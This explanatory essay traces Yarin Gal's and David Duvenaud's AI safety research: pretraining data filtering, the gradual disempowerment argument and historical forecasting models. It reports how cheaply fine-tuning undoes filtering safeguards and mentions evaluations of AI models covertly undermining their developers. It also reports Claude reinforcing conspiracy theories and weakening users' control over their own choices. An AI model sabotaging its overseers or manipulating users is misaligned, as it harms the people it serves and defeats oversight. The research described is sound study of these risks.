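Uncertainty is little help against misuse. If someone asks how to make a virus more dangerous, a model that is certain and correct is worse than one that is guessing. Misuse is hardest to prevent with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Developers can train such a model to refuse harmful requests, or try to erase its dangerous knowledge, but a few hundred steps of further training (fine-tuning) usually undo either.

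O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning the dangerous material at all. They made a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on topics relevant to biological threats, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version added a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

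*Deep Ignorance* uses keywords, rather than measured uncertainty, to decide which documents get a second check. Gal's thesis had suggested a similar approach based on uncertainty, with a fast model for easy inputs and a slower one for uncertain inputs.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. They tested the models on questions about fairly harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

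To test whether the models would stay without this knowledge, they fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the missing biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid those added safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

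The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when given the abstract of a biology paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both fine-tuned and given such text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies such as toxicity.

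An attacker who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run 10,000. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs under $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues had expected the data to be the main obstacle, because they took their own from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests that had cost over $200,000 to make.

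Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost ability took more computing in larger models, but cost only about $80 even in the largest. They conclude that filtering is "not durable" against someone with relevant data and a modest budget.

Suppressing the knowledge during training may work better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER* with medical knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model, and recovering it took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. So *Deep Ignorance* was a large advance on earlier safeguards, but filtering alone would only delay a determined attacker who has the right data.

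Christ Church's *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025) calls Gal the paper's senior author and quotes him describing open-weight models as a "massive challenge". The paper credits Stella Biderman of the non-profit EleutherAI with the original idea and lists Gal as one of three people who "offered extensive advising". The paper is good evidence that he works on safeguards, but weaker evidence of his own ideas about them.

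### Sorting the papers

OATML's *AI safety and AI for Good* and Gal's page on the group's site together list at least fifteen safety papers from 2024 to 2026 with Gal as an author.

| Subject | Papers | Is uncertainty the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unreliable answers | 2 | Yes |
| Checking steps of reasoning | 1 | Yes |
| Choosing which human preferences to collect | 1 | Yes |
| Filtering out or erasing dangerous knowledge | 2 | No |
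| Testing AI agents for harmfulness and AI-written code for security | 2 | No |
| Attacks on models and their safeguards | 7 | No |

The paper on human preferences counts as safety work only under a broad definition, because it mainly aims to make feedback cheaper to collect. The research on attacks looks for weaknesses that developers need to know about. By this count, about a quarter of Gal's recent safety papers rely on uncertainty.

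Xander Davies co-wrote eight of the eleven papers that don't use uncertainty and none of the four that do. Davies is Gal's doctoral student and leads the red teaming group at AISI, which attacks safeguards to improve them, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. This suggests that Gal's work on misuse owes more to his government role and his colleagues there than to his Cambridge training. Gal kept publishing work that uses uncertainty after he took that role, including the *Nature* paper and the tests on medicine and mathematics.

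### Gal's own students

Davies founded and led the Harvard AI Safety Team before coming to Oxford, so he did not get his interest in safety from Gal. Other OATML students were writing and speaking about safety before Gal joined the Taskforce. OATML records that Tim Rudner wrote a series of introductory papers on AI safety in March 2021, and that Jan Brauner gave talks on the risks of advanced AI in June 2022. In August 2023 Brauner published an article in *Time* that discussed the risk of human extinction from AI.

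Brauner and Sören Mindermann, another of the group's students, also wrote a *Science* paper with Geoffrey Hinton and others about extreme risks from AI, including an irreversible loss of human control. Gal was not a co-author. So his students were working on dangers that his 2016 definition left out, and at least some of them did so without him.

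## How did David Duvenaud come to work on gradual disempowerment?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, without a sudden takeover. Duvenaud co-wrote the 2025 paper that developed the idea. He was already worried about something similar in February 2022, when Vael Gates (2022), in *Interview with David Duvenaud*, asked him how he had come to his research and what he feared from AI.

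The earliest influence Duvenaud could remember was the website of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher who argues that beauty, humour and creativity can have technical definitions. The biggest influence was *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, a book by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Duvenaud called it "like Atlas Shrugged for Bayesian ideology", after Ayn Rand's novel. Jaynes's book made him feel that there was one simple way to handle all uncertainty and that people were needlessly sidelining it. He still thought Jaynes was mostly right.

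He then took up deep learning "reluctantly" because it worked so well, although he found it intellectually unsatisfying. He came to think that having a principled reason to use a method is "a really easy way to fool yourself" into working on something that isn't a good idea. He said that academics need a niche, so they tell themselves their principle will win in the long run, and that he might still be doing this himself. His criticism of principled reasons sounds like a comment on Bayesian methods, though he didn't say so.

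The published interview names neither Ghahramani nor Rasmussen, Duvenaud's two Cambridge advisors. This is weak evidence against their influence, because the text omits parts of the conversation, including his answer about when he first heard of AI safety. It is also unclear whether he read Jaynes before or after he arrived in Cambridge.

### What worried him in 2022

Duvenaud told Gates that he shared safety researchers' usual fear of machines that make themselves more and more powerful, but was just as worried about ordinary institutions. He expected AI that was "more reliable and useful than the average human worker" within about 50 years, and thought employers would have a huge incentive to replace people wherever they could. Most people might then have excellent video games but no power. He said people are right to want to feel useful, because once they stop being useful they will inevitably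 be marginalised. He compared them to monkeys, which have had no say in their future since a slightly smarter primate appeared.

He also expected people to notice too late. By then, turning the machines off would be ruinously expensive, and anyone who called for a return to human control would be easy to ignore. On this point he mentioned reading the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, and the 2025 paper cites both. This part of the argument can therefore be traced to a source outside Cambridge.

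Duvenaud called himself a "hanger-on to the AI safety world" and said that a large part of its appeal was the people, whose honesty with themselves impressed him. He estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on safety research, but he couldn't point to any concrete contribution to the field and was a little ashamed of having abandoned papers halfway. One problem he described was how to learn what people want from what they do when some of their actions are mistakes, such as a driver crashing by accident.

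Duvenaud also complained that as AI safety became mainstream, people were deliberately conflating it with problems such as stopping factory robots from injuring workers. He worried that someone would set up a big safety institute that was "all about self-driving cars", though he didn't think this would do much harm. Gal, another of Ghahramani's students, had used a fatal crash of a car with assisted driving as an example of an AI safety problem in his thesis. The two therefore meant quite different things by the term, and Duvenaud thought problems like the one in Gal's example were a distraction.

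### From Harvard to Anthropic

After Cambridge, Duvenaud was a postdoc with Ryan Adams in the Harvard Intelligent Probabilistic Systems group. He then moved to Toronto, where he kept working on probabilistic models, including Bayesian neural networks with infinitely many layers. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper on how an outside inspector could check a developer's claims about a model's training data.

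Duvenaud led the Alignment Evaluations team at Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, according to MATS. He and colleagues including Roger Grosse, his co-author on automatic model construction, developed tests of whether AI models could covertly undermine the companies that build them.

Duvenaud told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, in 2025 that he started working on gradual disempowerment partly by asking people at AI companies what would happen after they built an AI that did what they wanted. He expected governments to demand a version that never refused their orders. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he had spent two years asking people at the major labs, including founders, what a good future with such AI would look like. Hardly anyone had thought about it much, and he heard of almost no plan beyond solving alignment and avoiding an arms race. His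 account explains his change of subject more directly than anything in his Cambridge work.

### Two papers on uncertainty

He still worked on probability, however. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Daniel Johnson, Daniel Tarlow, Duvenaud and Chris Maddison (2024) proposed a way for a model to measure its own epistemic uncertainty. They train the model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. It predicts one answer, then "cheats" by seeing that answer before it predicts the other. Cheating doesn't help if the model's probabilities for the answers are already correct, so any improvement shows how much the model had to learn.

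Suppose a model has to predict tosses of two coins. It knows that the first coin is fair. It knows that the second has either two heads or two tails, but not which. It gives heads a 50% chance for both coins, so its stated confidence doesn't distinguish them. Semantic entropy doesn't either, since an even split between two answers always scores 0.69 nats. But after seeing one toss land heads, the model still gives 50% for the first coin and now gives 100% for the second. The uncertainty about a coin's true chance of heads is

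variance = P(both heads) − P(heads)²

For the fair coin this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For the other coin it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, the largest value possible.

Johnson and colleagues proved that a model good at cheating also makes well-calibrated estimates of how far its probabilities are from the true ones. The method needs two answers to each training question, which many datasets lack. Like semantic entropy, it also doesn't detect a shared misconception, because it measures uncertainty about the answers people give.

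*LLM Processes* (2024) is closer to Duvenaud's doctoral work. He wrote it with James Requeima, Dami Choi, and John Bronskill and Richard Turner of Cambridge. They gave a language model numerical data and a description in ordinary English, and had it produce a joint probability distribution over unknown values. The Automatic Statistician translated kernels into English, while LLM Processes start from English and need no kernel. The team used them for forecasting and modelling images, among other tasks. Neither paper is about disempowerment.

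### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full argument. Duvenaud is the last of its six authors, and David Krueger, formerly on the Cambridge faculty, is another. The paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the need disappears, and deliberate steering gets weaker as well, since a strike, for example, has no force if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

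In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has been stable for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. If AI replaces workers, money stops flowing mainly to them, and firms have less reason to make what those workers want. A company that insisted on close human oversight would tend to lose business to one that didn't. In the milder version, people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

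States depend on people for taxes, and for soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours. He also mentioned Norway, a strong democracy that shares its oil wealth, so a state that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes may still treat them well. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens for almost everything else.

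The argument about culture is the most speculative, and Duvenaud credits Kulveit with developing it. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, rejected violence and sex. If AI systems created ideas and passed them to one another, an idea could destroy its human followers and still spread.

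Using one of these systems to repair another could simply move the problem. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on it for money while it no longer depended on them for taxes. Companies that grew rich from automation could also spend more on lobbying and advertising. No AI has to plot against anyone for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

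This argument rests on economics, political history and theories of how cultures evolve, and no step in it uses Bayesian inference, calibration or any other method for measuring uncertainty. Duvenaud did tell 80,000 Hours there is a 70% to 80% chance that by 2100 the world will have lost almost everything he values, whether gradually or suddenly. He said his figure would be only 5% or 10% if he were happy with whatever beings won the competition. His estimate therefore depends heavily on his values, and he did not calculate it from a model.

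### Would aligned AI warn us?

Duvenaud says the biggest reason for hope is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming and avoid it. But he replies that seeing a disaster coming may not be enough to prevent it, as with the First World War, because each side's efforts to protect itself can make things worse. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that was fully on the citizens' side, since it could help them organise against the government.

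In his LessWrong replies, Duvenaud says he is not certain about this. He thinks it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. If several states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or each might try to be the first to make binding threats. He concedes that "we might be fine" if coordination turns out to be easy, though nobody knows whether it will.

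Another objection is that people would own the machines and collect the profits. Duvenaud responds by pointing to the English aristocracy, who had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison shows that owners can lose their position, but the aristocrats did not starve. He admits that he has no decisive argument that people couldn't collect a small share of the profits forever.

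Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that the gradual disempowerment paper includes only feedback that makes disempowerment worse and leaves out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their work tend to organise, as the Luddites did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers did when they struck over AI in 2023. The European Union, China and the United States also have such different institutions that AI is unlikely to spread through them in the same way. Jedlička therefore expects sharp turns and open conflict rather than a smooth decline. He thinks even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

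He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised resistance, beyond suggesting that AI-run security forces could suppress it. Differences between countries may not help much, though. The paper points out that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Duvenaud also expects conflict. He told 80,000 Hours that unemployed citizens might become full-time activists, and that this would give governments a reason to restrict their freedom.

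Much of the disagreement is about timing. The writers could strike because studios still needed them, so resistance is likely to work best while people still do most of the work. Jedlička concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it. By then, in Duvenaud's view, people would have lost most of their leverage.

### What people ask Claude to decide

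Some evidence comes from how people already use AI. Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it was weakening users' control over their own beliefs and choices. In some, Claude reinforced conspiracy theories or passed absolute moral judgements. In others, it drafted personal messages that users sent word for word.

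Fewer than 0.1% of conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample, carried a severe risk of disempowerment. The rate was much higher when people talked about relationships and other personal matters, and the potential for disempowerment increased over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations where that potential was greater.

The ratings fit one part of the argument, that companies competing to please their users may weaken them. But people may simply be more grateful for help with personal problems, where the risk is also concentrated. The study is also about individuals who rely too heavily on a chatbot, so it doesn't test the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that governments and companies treat people they no longer need worse than before.

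### Forecasting from 1930

One of the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues recommend also involves probability. They call for better forecasting tools, so that people can act before they lose the power to. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that politicians would find it easier to take costly precautions if a model that everyone trusted predicted disaster without them.

He proposed testing whether a language model deserves such trust by training one only on text written before some past date and asking it to predict later events. If a method worked for predicting the 1940s from 1930, researchers could then try it on the 2030s. He wanted the model to predict whole headlines because asking a specific question, such as whether Lithuania will invade Canada, already makes the event seem more likely.

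Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a first attempt, a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising it found each one, in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes

For a description 100 bytes long, an increase of 0.1 means the model assigns the text a probability about 1,000 times lower. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of the rise may come from new words and styles of writing rather than from the events themselves. Duvenaud had warned of this in the podcast, saying a president's new nickname could dominate the score.

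Some text from after 1930 was also accidentally included in the model's training data, so it has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which could make it seem better at forecasting than it is. Even so, its answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

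Duvenaud hopes that tests on past events will show which kinds of prediction deserve confidence. He most wants forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy, but Levine and colleagues have not yet reported a test of such forecasts.
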